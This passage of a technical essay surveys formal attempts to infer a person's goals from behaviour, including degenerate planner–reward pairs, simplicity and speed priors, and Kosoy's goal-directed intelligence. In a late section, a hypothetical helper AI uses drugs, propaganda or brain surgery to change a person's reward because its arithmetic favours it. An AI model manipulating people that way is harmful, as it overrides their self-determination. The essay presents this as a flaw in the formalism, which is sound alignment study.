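so that an action earns less the further its number is from the number of the policy's own action. A greedy planner can first ask for the value of action 1, work out from the answer which action ought to be best, and then ask for the value of that action. If the answer is 1, the planner can stop, because no reward is allowed to exceed 1. If it is anything else, the planner checks all the actions in the ordinary way, so it picks a best action whatever the reward. When the walker's policy steps left, the third of its four moves, the first answer is 0.5, which points to the third move, and the second answer is 1. The policy runs twice per decision however many actions there are, and this costs one bit under Kt. The person with 2^500 possible messages would cost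 one extra bit too, plus a somewhat longer wrapper.

A critic who rejected both tricks would gain little. Kt would then count heavily against the greedy pair for agents with many possible actions, but (p_π, 0) would be no more complex than before, and a helper who accepted that pair would still think that the smoker wants nothing.

### Limiting one side, or balancing the two

Some people have suggested limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann dismiss this because the pair (p_π, 0) has the simplest possible reward, and the greedy and anti-greedy pairs have planners of minimal complexity.

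In the walker example, a 20-bit limit on the reward rules out R_π. It also rules out the explanation that the walker enjoys its 40 detours, because that reward takes more than 300 bits. The limit allows the intended reward, which takes 10 bits, but it also allows the zero reward, so it only helps if something else rules out the zero reward. A limit on the planner is worse, because the greedy planner takes a few lines of code, while the intended planner contains the walker's mistakes and takes 503 bits. Any limit strict enough to exclude a pair would exclude the intended one first.

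Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This rules out all three standard degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly all its complexity on one side. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most proposals of this kind came from wanting to get around their result, not from a principled view of what planners and rewards are. It isn't obvious why anyone's aims should take as many bits to describe as their weaknesses. The walker's aims and weaknesses don't take equal numbers of bits, so the requirement also excludes the intended pair. The false account that treats every detour as a taste is much closer to balanced, with about 200 bits in the planner and 325 in the reward.

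The requirement also allows new degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is the mixed pair, which splits the states between (p_π, 0) and (p_g, R_π). Suppose its rule divides the grid into a left and a right half, with 20 of the 40 deviations in each. On the left the planner ignores the reward and follows the policy, so it has to contain the policy for that half. On the right the planner is greedy, and the reward contains the policy. Describing the policy for either half takes 200 bits for the path planner, 10 for the goal and about 150 for the deviations, so the planner and the reward each take roughly 360 bits plus their part of the wrapper. The pair is therefore balanced, but its reward still gives no information about where the walker wants to go.

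This pair takes little more than 513 bits as a single program, because the path planner and the goal need to appear only once. Kt and KT add the lengths of two separate programs, so the planner and the goal appear twice and the total is about 720 bits.

Cutting the program for π in two avoids the repetition. The planner contains the first half, and the reward's values encode the second, with a 1 for each one and a 0 for each zero, in a fixed order of states and actions. The planner reads these values, joins the halves and runs the result. Other rewards may encode text that doesn't run properly, so the planner needs a time limit and a default action. The reward reveals almost nothing about the agent's aims, because its values are just the second half of a piece of code. The total is again 513 bits plus a wrapper, and the cut can be moved to give whatever proportion is required.

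### A policy written down in another universe

Kokotajlo worried, at the end of his reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, that the shortest program for a person's policy might have nothing to do with that person's brain. He imagined a deterministic universe with fairly simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve, run enormous simulations that include our universe, and write down a person's policy in giant flaming letters. "Run this universe until the flaming letters appear, then read them out" would then be a very short program for the policy.

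The length of the description depends on what else the beings write. Suppose the laws of their universe take 1,000 bits to describe and the rule for recognising and reading the letters takes another 1,000. If they wrote down the policies of ten billion people, picking out the smoker's would take about 33 more bits, for a total of about 2,033, whereas a simulation of his brain might take a billion. But if they wrote down every possible policy, the description would be no shorter than a direct one, because finding the right policy would take as many bits as describing it directly.

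The scenario is an instance of a more general argument about simplicity priors in Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A lawful universe can take very few bits to specify and still produce very rich behaviour. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Some of these universes probably contain agents with preferences. If these agents realise that someone elsewhere is making predictions with a simplicity prior, they have a reason to produce output that will influence those predictions.

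The online post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the full simplicity prior, so beings inside a program can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does. A reply in the post's discussion concedes that such beings would have to predict more efficiently than the procedure they want to influence, but argues that algorithms for the same task nearly always differ in efficiency. The objection is weaker against the flaming letters, which require the beings only to simulate the smoker. But it makes the beings' motive harder to explain, since they would have little reason to write out a stranger's policy unless they expected somebody to look for it.

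If the policy in the letters is correct, an observer who reads it will predict the smoker perfectly. But the program contains only some laws and a rule for reading letters, and no part of it represents his aims. The degenerate pairs are now only as long as the new program plus a wrapper. Writing down the intended pair takes additional bits, because she would have to find his brain inside the simulation and extract a planner and a reward from it. The problem is worse if she has seen only some of his behaviour, because the beings could write a policy that matches everything she has seen and differs elsewhere in whatever way suits them.

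Kokotajlo suggested that a speed prior might do better, though it might not. Under Kt, which adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, the improvement is slight. A simulation of 10^60 steps adds about 199 bits, so the complexity of the program that reads the letters rises from 2,033 bits to 2,232, still a tiny fraction of a billion.

Filan and colleagues prove two results that seem more encouraging. The first is that the strings no program can produce within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. This bound doesn't apply to the smoker's policy if a simulation of his brain produces it reasonably fast, even though another way of producing it is slow.

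Their second result compares fast and slow programs for the same growing sequence. If the slow programs keep falling further behind, their share of the weight eventually vanishes. But the proof bounds that share by the ratio of the fast program's running time to the slow programs', multiplied by 2 to the power of the fast program's length. If the fast program is a billion-bit simulation of a brain, the bound guarantees nothing until the slow programs are 2^1,000,000,000 times slower. Also, most of the time it takes to reach the letters is a single delay at the start. If the beings had written out an efficient program for the smoker's behaviour, everything after that delay could run as fast as the simulation of his brain, and the slow program wouldn't keep falling behind.

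KT would certainly exclude the simulated universe, by assigning it a complexity of 10^60 bits. It would also restore the bias toward memorised behaviour that gave the walker's lookup table such a low complexity.

Armstrong answered Kokotajlo by pointing to Proposition 10. Kokotajlo agreed that the argument applies to a speed prior as much as to a simplicity prior, but thought that the intended pair might still be the least complex way to generate the policy when the measure includes running time. Proposition 10 doesn't rule this out. A finite brain has to make decisions quickly, so such a measure could favour programs that work more like a brain, and those programs might contain recognisable versions of the person's aims. The negated pair would still be only a few bits more complex, because finding the lowest total takes no longer than finding the highest.

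## Scores that charge for the reward and credit the policy's difficulty

Every measure so far adds the complexity of the planner to that of the reward and favours the pair with the smallest total. No total can be much smaller than the complexity of the policy, and some degenerate pair always comes close to that minimum. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed comparing the goal with the policy instead. In her proposal, a goal explains a policy well if it is much simpler than any policy that achieves it to the same degree. The goal "win at chess" takes only a few pages of rules to state, while a policy that plays well is much more complex. The goal "do exactly what this man does" is as complex as the man's behaviour, so it does not explain that behaviour.

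Kosoy's proposal formalizes an idea similar to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thought the stance is justified when it helps people predict, and Kosoy also requires it to be an efficient description.

### The definition

By Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some beliefs ζ and some utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

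if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

U assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations. ζ is a probability distribution representing the agent's beliefs about how its environment responds to its actions, and E_ζπ[U] is the expected utility of following π if those beliefs are right. C measures complexity in bits and may count computing resources as well as program length. ζ₀ is a reference distribution that gives each environment a weight of about 2^−C. D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from ζ₀. It is zero if ζ is the same as ζ₀, and infinite if ζ gives zero probability to something to which ζ₀ gives positive probability.

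For a given goal and beliefs, the largest possible g is therefore the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, minus the complexity of the goal, minus the charge for the beliefs.

One policy that does at least as well as π is π itself. Setting π′ = π gives

g ≤ C(π) − C(U) − D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ)

If U is the contrived reward R_π, which gives a reward of 1 for each action that π would take, then C(U) is about the same as C(π), and g is at most about zero.

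The zero utility function needs a different argument, because C(0) is tiny and this inequality would allow g to be almost as large as C(π). Every policy does equally well under zero utility, so the condition must also hold for the simplest policies, such as always stepping up. This again limits g to about zero.

The grid walker from earlier shows how the four rewards compare. Its goal takes 10 bits, its path planner 200 and its 40 deviations 303. Suppose that "always step up", the zero function and a sign change take 5 bits each, and that turning π into R_π takes 15. For now, let C be program length alone, and leave out the charge for beliefs, which is the same for every goal.

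| Utility function | Simplest policy that does at least as well as the walker | Bits in that policy | Bits in the utility | Largest possible g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, reach the goal quickly | the path planner, aimed at the goal | 210 | 10 | 200 |
| 0 | always step up | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| −R | always step up | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| R_π | the walker's own policy | 513 | 528 | −15 |

The intended goal now leads by 200 bits or more, whereas under the simplicity prior the intended pair led by only 10 to 30.

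The walker gets no credit for mistakes, because a policy without them does better and takes 303 fewer bits to describe. A walker who made no mistakes would therefore have the same score.

Treating the mistakes as preferences barely changes the score. A utility function that rewards the 40 detours is 303 bits longer than R, but the simplest policy that satisfies it is also 303 bits longer, because it has to make all the detours. The score falls only by the length of the rule that sets the rewards and penalties. So this score, like the simplicity prior, barely distinguishes an agent that makes detours by mistake from one that likes making them.

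### The wrapper objection

A critic argued to Kosoy that a reward like the one Leike and colleagues used needs only a small wrapper around the policy, so one can represent any policy as maximising a reward while adding almost nothing to the description length. Kosoy replied that this small extra length is very large by her standard. She requires an acceptable goal to be far shorter than the policy, so the extra length should be well below zero.

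The critic then argued that the wrapper guarantees C(π) ≤ C(U) + e for some small constant e, because any trick for compressing the reward would also compress the policy. Kosoy answered that this holds for the contrived reward but need not hold for other rewards.

The difference is in how one gets from the reward to the action. With R_π, one can try each action and see which earns 1. With a reward for winning at chess, no move earns anything until the game ends, so one has to search for a move that leads to a win.

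However, if C counts only program length, the critic's inequality also applies to chess, since "the optimal policy for U and ζ" takes K(U) + K(ζ) bits plus a constant for the planner. That policy does at least as well as any other, so if g subtracts K(ζ) for the beliefs, it can't exceed that constant. The walker's lead of 200 bits is exactly the length of its path planner. A planner that could handle any task might take a few thousand bits, but its length wouldn't grow with the task's difficulty.

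Kosoy raised this difficulty herself. She wanted a gap that could grow without limit, so that no change of language could create or remove it, and she gave two ways to get one.

One is to count computation. She represents a policy as a finite machine. A circuit carries out the machine's steps, and a program produces the circuit. The complexity C combines five quantities: the length of the program, the time and memory it needs to produce the circuit, and the time and memory the circuit needs to run. For a system that learns, producing the circuit corresponds to training and running it to use. The times enter as logarithms, so searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program.

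Suppose an agent receives a new random string every morning and earns a reward of 1 if it finds a number that, combined with the string, makes a cryptographic hash function give an output starting with forty zeros. Checking a number takes one use of the function, but finding one that works takes about 2^40 attempts, as far as anybody knows, and no preparation helps because the string is new. If each doubling of the time adds one bit to the complexity score, the policy is about 40 bits more complex than the goal. Requiring eighty zeros increases the gap to about 80 bits, although the goal's description is hardly any longer.

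Kt also penalizes time, but it penalizes every explanation for the time needed to generate the policy. Here, the time a good policy needs counts in favour of the goal, because it makes success harder to explain without the goal.

Kosoy's other solution does not penalize computation, and she added it as a correction after first thinking that no such version existed. Let ζ₀ be the *Solomonoff prior*, a mixture of all computable environments weighted by their simplicity. No program computes the mixture as a whole. The optimal policy for U and ζ₀ is therefore clearly defined, but no program can carry it out, so this definition does not limit the complexity of the policies that programs can carry out. Doing better and better against the mixture can require facts that no short program could work out, such as which of the environments' programs ever finish.

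Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed if no computable policy can match it. No physical agent could qualify, because its own policy is computable and g can't exceed K(π) − K(U). The walker gains nothing from this version either, because a 210-bit policy outperforms it.

Kosoy points out that her measure changes by at most a constant between languages. She contrasts it with Legg and Hutter's measure, which tests an agent across all computable environments. In some languages, the best agent by that measure repeats a single action forever, because any other action might lead to an inescapable hell.

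Both versions are hard to apply. Showing that an agent has any positive g requires ruling out every simpler policy that does as well, including those nobody has thought of. In the puzzle with forty zeros, nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. Kosoy lists the difficulty of calculating g, even from a policy's own program, among the open problems.

### Contrived beliefs

Kosoy says that writing the policy into either the beliefs or the utility function fails because no gap remains. This is right for the utility function, but the divergence in her definition doesn't ensure it for the beliefs.

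The divergence penalises ζ for giving too little weight to anything ζ₀ includes, but not for what ζ adds. If ζ gives ζ₀ a weight of w and the rest to some other environment, the divergence is at most log₂(1/w), however complicated the other environment is.

Suppose an agent's step in each of 1,024 cells was picked at random. Its policy is a table of 2,048 bits, and it isn't pursuing anything. Suppose it also believes, as in the earlier construction, that any departure from the table leads to a pit with no way out. It gives this belief nearly all the weight and ζ₀ a weight of 2^−20. If the agent sees the cells in random order, any policy that departs from the table soon risks the pit, and no gain under ζ₀ makes up for that risk. Only a policy that copies the table does as well, and describing one takes 2,048 bits. The score subtracts at most 20 bits for the agent's beliefs and 30 bits for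 the wish to avoid the pit, which leaves a goal-directed intelligence of nearly 2,000 bits.

Penalizing the complexity of ζ itself, as in Kosoy's first sketch, closes this gap, because the imagined world has to contain the whole table and is therefore as complex as the policy. Penalizing the divergence has the advantage of excluding agents that are dogmatically certain of a simple falsehood, and a score could penalize both.

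### Why the opposite goal scores badly

The walker does about as badly as possible under −R. Nearly any policy does at least as well, and the simplest of them takes five bits to describe. Under the simplicity prior, −R stayed within c bits of R because the planner could include a second minus sign that cancelled the first. Kosoy's definition has no free planner and scores every goal by how well the agent achieves it, so nothing cancels the minus sign in −R.

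Whether this is an implicit normative assumption depends on how one uses the score. If the score is used only to measure which outcomes a policy brings about that simpler policies would not, it is a definition and needs no defence. But a helper who takes U to be what the agent wants also assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants.

The premise is expressed by the ≥ that the definition uses to compare expected utilities. Replacing it with ≤ makes the definition pick out the goals that an agent is remarkably good at defeating, so −R scores about what R scored before, and R scores about what −R did. The walker's policy shows that the walker is very far from ordinary on the scale from −R to R, but the choice of ≥ determines which end we say it wants to be at.

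*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes a way to find a person's values inside an AI system's model of the world. It adapts Kosoy's later work and explicitly states the premise that humans are likely to be good at optimising their own utility functions. It compares this premise to the near-rationality assumptions that Shah and colleagues needed in their experiments.

The premise is weaker than the usual one that people act optimally, since an agent can make many mistakes and still beat every simple policy, but it can still mislead. Suppose the smoker wants to be healthy and his visits to the kiosk are a weakness. If policies are judged by health, his rivals are all those that do at least as well as his, and each cigarette he smokes makes it easier for a simpler policy to be one of them. If they are judged by the supply of cigarettes, he does very well, since he gets to the kiosk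 in the rain, keeps back enough money and knows which shops open on holidays. A reward for cigarettes may therefore score higher than a reward for health.

### Comparing the agent with random policies

*Finding Goals in the World Model* measures difficulty by chance instead of by the simplest rival. Its g is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random does as well as the agent or better. A utility function then gets a weight proportional to

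2^(g − K(U))

so that a goal gains one bit for each halving of that probability and loses one for each bit of its own length.

The result depends heavily on how the random policy is drawn, which the proposal leaves open. If every table of 1,024 steps is equally likely, only one in 2^2048 follows the walker's policy everywhere, so the contrived reward R_π is credited with 2,048 bits and charged 528, for a net score of 1,520. For the real goal, most cells of an open grid have two equally good steps out of four, and about one table in 2^1085 contains no mistakes. The real goal would therefore score only 1,085 − 10 = 1,075 bits even if the walker were flawless, well below the contrived reward. If policies are instead drawn with weights of 2^−K, the chance of drawing the walker's own is about 2^−513, and R_π's score falls to 513 − 528 = −15.

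The proposal also predicts that the method will treat people's irrationalities as a lower g and not as exceptions written into the utility function. With equal weights on g and K(U), the walker's tastes are a counterexample, as they were under Kosoy's score, because adding 303 bits of tastes makes success 303 bits harder and the score stays the same. The proposal says the right balance is probably not one to one and suggests finding it by testing on simple agents. If each bit of utility counts double, the plain goal scores 210 − 20 = 190, and the goal with tastes scores below −100. The method would then confidently call the detours mistakes, even for a walker who really enjoyed them.

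*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines another score related to Kosoy's. An agent's *telos* is the complexity of its behaviour, plus a constant, minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that the behaviour optimises. The complexity of a utility function includes the bits needed to single out the agent's behaviour from the other behaviours that are optimal for that function. Every behaviour is optimal for the zero utility function, so singling out the agent's behaviour takes nearly as many bits as describing it directly, and the zero function gives a telos close to zero.

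The post gives a paperclip maximiser as an example of high telos and a pocket calculator as an example of low telos, with humans somewhere between. But the post's definition requires exactly optimal behaviour. If the agent makes a single mistake, the plain goal no longer qualifies, and the utility function has to include the mistake as a taste or an exception. Kosoy avoids this by asking which policies do at least as well as the agent.

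### Scores based on prediction

Kosoy's score does not measure how accurately a goal predicts the agent's actions. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* that depends only on this accuracy. For a given utility function, they consider softmax planners of every degree of rationality, pick the one that best predicts the policy, and calculate how much better it predicts the policy than a uniform guess does.

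In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, a utility function that values cheese gets a score of 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for the same utility function, because the range of planners includes those with negative rationality, which make the worst outcomes the most likely. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number leaves the score unchanged, so U and −U always get the same score. They argue that doing extremely badly is as unlikely to be an accident as doing extremely well. They also describe a signed version of the score, which is negative when the policy does worse than random.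 The sign has to be added separately, and the ≥ in Kosoy's definition plays a similar role.

The measure doesn't penalize complex utility functions. The paper acknowledges that every deterministic policy would get the maximum score if the utility function could depend freely on the system's own actions. The measure prevents this by limiting what the utility function may refer to, and the paper mentions a complexity penalty as an alternative.

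Some overfitting remains even with this limit. In one experiment, an agent crosses a small windy grid beside a cliff to reach a goal region of one to four squares. As the researchers enlarged the region, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence of a purpose. But the score stayed high when they used a neural network to search for the utility function with the highest score. The agent always walked to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true one did. A penalty for complexity might not correct this, since a small region takes no longer to describe than a large one.

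Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* pursues a utility function, usually choosing a best action but choosing another with probability ε. They give the two kinds equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to calculate which is more probable given the behaviour.

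Whether these scores distinguish opposite goals depends on the number of actions, because the error rate ε can take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose a system makes 25 separate choices and always picks the best action by u. With two actions, an agent that wants −u and almost always errs predicts the same choices, so u and −u tie. With four actions, an agent that wants −u and always errs avoids u's worst action but picks at random among the other three. Averaged over ε, the choices then take about 4.7 bits to describe under u and 44.3 under −u. u scores better because random errors under −u don't reliably produce u's best action. A planner that deliberately chose the worst action would remove this advantage, but the model doesn't include one.

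Contrived goals cause more trouble. A program for a device can contain a utility function and a general planner, which Orseau and colleagues call an interpreter. They note that, with a simplicity prior on both kinds of explanation, describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the interpreter's length to the description. The same constant limits Kosoy's g when C counts only program length.

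One proposed remedy is a speed prior for devices, which adds the base-2 logarithm of a device's running time to its description length. The agent's planning time is still not counted, so contrived goals can again give the lower total. Suppose a device takes 500 bits to describe and runs for 2^20 steps, for a total of 520 bits. Rewriting it as an agent with a contrived 515-bit utility function takes only 515 bits, so even a mindless reflex would look like an agent. The proposal compensates by counting each bit of the utility function twice. The contrived agent's total is then 1,030 bits, so the device is preferred, while the total for an agent with a simple 10-bit goal rises by only 10 bits.

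The experiments avoided the problem by allowing only four goals, each a balloon of a different colour. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device by a margin of about 28 bits. A goal of running in circles would have predicted the behaviour at least as well, but it was not one of the four.

### Compression without goals

These scores assume that when a short utility function accounts for a complicated policy, it describes a goal. A critic of utility functions in general disputes this using the example of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. One can probably write an *energy function* that is lowest when the network's internal values are those of its normal operation. The network then "minimises energy" whenever it runs. The function would refer only to weights and activations, and would reveal little about what the characters in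 the model's text want.

The critic guesses that the exact energy function would be about as complex as the network, in which case it would get no credit under Kosoy's score. The critic expects the reply that a real goal must be shorter than the policy, and adds that an approximate energy function could also be shorter than the policy and just as uninformative as the exact one.

Kosoy's definition excludes many of these too. If the approximate function is easy to minimise, a policy that minimises it is hardly more complex than the function itself and does at least as well as the network by that function's standard. That leaves almost no gap between the complexity of the function and the difficulty of matching the network. The objection therefore succeeds only against functions that are short but hard to minimise. Someone would also have to rewrite them as utilities over actions and observations,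 because the definition doesn't cover internal values. Such functions may exist, and the definition doesn't require a high-scoring U to be one that people would recognise as a goal. Another commenter later said he would happily use such an alien theory of people if it predicted them better. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but someone trying to help people needs to know what they want.

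A policy can also have several high-scoring goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove, for their own measure, that if a system affects a target only through certain intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for some goal about those variables as for any goal about the target. For example, if a man's work affects his supply of cigarettes only through the money he earns, he will look at least as intent on money as on cigarettes. A helper who concluded that he wanted money for its own sake might stop him from spending it.

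Kosoy conjectured that the error can't be this large when the agent is sufficiently intelligent. Suppose π has very high goal-directed intelligence for both U and Ũ, each with suitable beliefs. Then, according to the conjecture, a policy that is optimal for Ũ earns nearly as much by U as the best policy for U does, and the shortfall becomes arbitrarily small if the intelligence is high enough. Kosoy considered the conjecture especially important because it opposes Armstrong's thesis that one can't deduce preferences from behaviour alone.

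A commenter objected that one couldn't infer U, because two different utility functions could share an optimal policy. Kosoy replied that inferring U wasn't necessarily the aim, since a helper only needs to act well according to U. Kosoy would like to watch someone do the best they can with limited computing power and work out what they would do with more. That doesn't require distinguishing between two goals that lead to the same actions.

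The conjecture would have given the smoker's helper a good answer, at least if the smoker were intelligent enough in this sense. But Kosoy added that she thought her formal statement of it was false, although another version might work. Without such a result, the score can reject R_π and −R but still leave several serious candidates that imply very different actions.

Vanessa Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, which she hopes would reliably learn a user's values and act on them, though she presents this as a hypothesis. She has since published mostly on the learning theory that such a protocol would need, including forms of prediction in which a learner may give several answers at once.

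*measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* first measures an agent's intelligence by how well it achieves things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as collecting energy. It then compares agents of equal intelligence to see how they differ. A machine that makes paperclips and one that makes staples both gather energy, and what each builds with it is the natural candidate for its goal. This avoids assuming a utility function at the start, but it still relies on agents that are good at gathering resources also being good at using them, whereas a smoker may earn a steady living and still fail to quit.

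The same post considers an agent guided by a value for each state, which must equal the highest value among the states reachable next. If the starting state leads to a left state worth 1 or a right state worth 3, the start must be worth 3. Reversing every sign makes the left state worth −1 and the right state and the start worth −3, which breaks the rule because the highest reachable value is now −1. Someone who could read these values inside the agent, and knew that it chose the state with the highest one, could therefore tell the goal from its opposite, whereas the policy alone shows only that the agent goes right.

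## What information beyond the policy can settle

Values stored inside an agent, like those in the last example, are information that its policy doesn't contain. How much of this information an observer needs depends on what she wants to do. To write down the intended pair, she needs at most the excess d, or K((p, R) | π\*) bits, because anyone who had a program of that length could send it to her.

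The missing bits may be very hard to guess but easy to send. If d were 2,000, the simplicity prior would give the intended pair a probability of about 2^−2000, but about 300 words of English contain 2,000 bits of information.

### How few bits would do

A helper can often manage with less than the whole pair. She doesn't need the planner once she has the reward, and she doesn't need the exact reward if she can find a policy σ of her own that has low regret under it. If she can tolerate a regret of ε, the number of bits she needs is

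min K(σ | π\*) over all σ with Reg(σ, R) ≤ ε

The information a helper needs beyond the policy is never much more than K(R | π\*), because a fixed program can compute her best policy from the reward and the environment, and she already knows the environment. She may need far less. Suppose she does the smoker's shopping for ten days. If her only options are to buy cigarettes every day or never, she needs one bit. If she can decide afresh each day, she has 1,024 plans to choose from, so ten bits are enough to identify the best one, however complicated his aims are.

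She can also round the reward. Suppose the rounded reward is within δ of the true reward for every state and action. Over T steps, she may overrate her own plan by up to δT and underrate the best plan by up to the same amount, so her regret is at most 2δT. An accuracy of 0.1 limits her regret over the ten days to 2, out of a possible 20. An accuracy of 0.001 limits it to 0.02, but takes about 6.6 more bits for each entry in the reward table.

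*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a related proof for observers who already know the planner. If they watch an agent in several environments whose transition matrices (the tables of where each action leads) are linearly independent, the reward they infer will also work in a new environment, even if they can't fully identify the true reward.

Armstrong told Kokotajlo that two bits are enough to exclude the standard degenerate pairs. Two bits can pick one item from a list of four, here the three degenerate pairs and the intended one. But, as with his remark about rejecting single rewards, other pairs almost as degenerate would remain, such as the one that ignores the reward on weekdays and is greedy at weekends. Suppose d is 300 and the three standard pairs have 15/16 of the total weight. Excluding them makes the intended pair 16 times as probable, raising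 its probability from 2^−300 to 2^−296.

A general rule can exclude far more pairs than a list can. "The planner is perfectly rational" is only a few words long but rules out almost every planner. However, a rule that identifies the intended pair can only be so short. Suppose a program can check whether a pair obeys the rule, and the intended pair is the first to pass when all the compatible pairs are checked in some standard order. The rule and a fixed search program would then produce the intended pair from π\*, so the rule must be at least d bits long, minus a constant. A very short rule can identify the intended pair only if d is small or if the rule also refers to data from outside the policy, which can supply the missing bits.

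### Normative assumptions and Alice's algorithm

Armstrong and Mindermann call rules of this kind normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. People could all share a false assumption about physics, but their agreement is better evidence about the intended pair, which is by definition the one they would accept.

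In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents," Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward will be enough for the rest to be learned from data. They expect useful assumptions to lie somewhere between assuming that people are rational apart from random noise, which is too strong, and assuming only simplicity, which is too weak. An appendix illustrates one approach, looking at how an agent reaches its decisions.

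The appendix returns to Alice's poker hand, in which she calls Bob's bet either because she wants the money or because she wants to flatter him by losing. The five shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven, and Alice holds two more kings. Bob could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, and only the two remaining tens would beat her. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two algorithms that she might be following:

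- The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if the chance is above one half. Here it is 989 in 990, so she calls.
- The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, and calls if the chance is below one half. Bob has been betting confidently, so the estimate is low and she calls.

Alice seems to want the money if she follows the first algorithm, and to want Bob if she follows the second. The algorithms give the same action in this hand but not in every hand. If her cards were good and Bob seemed nervous, the first would call and the second would fold. An observer who knew Alice's whole policy could therefore tell which algorithm fits it, but still couldn't rule out that Alice follows the first algorithm, wants to lose, and always acts against her own wishes.

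To exclude this Alice, the observer has to assume that the step that turns an estimate into an action expresses what the agent wants. This assumption is normative but very general. It applies to every hand Alice plays and to many other programs, so the observer can specify it once and reuse it.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading an algorithm this way works only if its variables mean what their names suggest. If a programmer took the variable that estimates Alice's chance of winning and renamed it "chance of losing", the program would run exactly as before, but a reader who trusted the name would get Alice's aim backwards. A more reliable test is to compute the estimate for thousands of hands and check whether it is high when Alice goes on to win. Signals in a human brain have no labels, so an observer has to work out which signals stand for what. Philosophers call this the symbol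 grounding problem.

Even the correct reward may not tell a helper everything she needs. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can either leave a person alone or use propaganda, drugs or brain surgery to make him maximise some other reward Rᵃ. The person's policy includes what he would do after treatment. On one account, he is rational throughout, and wants one thing if left alone and Rᵃ if treated. On another, he wants the same thing in both cases, and the treatment overrides that preference. Both accounts fit his policy, and most people would choose the second.

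Suppose a helper gives the first account a probability of only 0.01. Left alone, the man would earn 10 by his original reward. Treatment would reduce this to 9.5, but it would also give him a wish so easy to satisfy that he would earn 100 by Rᵃ. The expected total after treatment is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so she treats him. If he is not fully rational, she gains even without the first account by turning him into a perfect maximiser of his own reward. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination. Somebody has to specify which changes to a person count as help, because his behaviour doesn't determine this.

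### What people say about themselves

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, a commenter objected that the theorem requires only compatibility with the policy and leaves out other evidence. People say that they would exercise instead of watching television if they were more rational, and they would disagree if told that they want nothing. The commenter argued that such statements are evidence about how to divide behaviour into a planner and a reward, and that they seem to rule out the degenerate pairs. The theorem might still apply to a mind picked at random from all possible minds. But for an alien from our own universe, an observer could also use knowledge of how its species evolved and what it says it values.

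Armstrong replied that a statement is an act, and that the observer needs some way to judge whether the speaker is being truthful. He thought brain data raise the same difficulty, because someone has to interpret the signals before inferring preferences from them.

Armstrong is right that speech alone doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs, because what the smoker says is part of his policy. If he wants nothing and follows a script, the script includes saying "I want to quit."

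However, the observer can treat these statements as evidence by adding the short assumption that what people say about their own aims is mostly true. "I want to quit" then counts against the zero reward. "I shouldn't have bought those" counts against R_π, under which he never makes a mistake. "I want to be healthy" counts against the reward for ruining his health. His statements can also supply many of the labels that distinguish his mistakes from his tastes. Most of the remaining description length comes from the exceptions, since people lie, deceive themselves and give different answers when the order of the questions changes.

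In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks a person for more demonstrations, this time focusing on task features that the first ones neglected. The method assumes that the same reward underlies both sets of demonstrations but that the person's rationality differs between them. It assigns high rationality to the features the robot asked about and low rationality to the rest. The researchers chose the two levels by testing on simulated human feedback. Asking gives the robot new evidence, but what it infers from that evidence depends on how closely it assumes people attend to the features it asks about.

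A similar problem arises when AI developers train a system on people's ratings of its answers. Many methods assign a level of rationality to each rater or each type of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that adjusting this level for a whole situation that tends to cause bias gives less weight to every response in it, including those from people who avoided the bias. The paper proposes adjusting the level for each response instead. The method then needs a way to recognise a biased response, which again requires deciding which influences count as mistakes.

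An observer also needs a way to interpret brain data. Suppose some signal in the smoker's brain rises before every purchase. It might reflect desire, dread or the expectation of buying something. The observer could find out by measuring the signal in situations where he already knows what the smoker wants.

### One planner and several known rewards

If an observer also watches the person do tasks whose reward she knows, she can learn how he plans and apply this to tasks whose reward she doesn't know.

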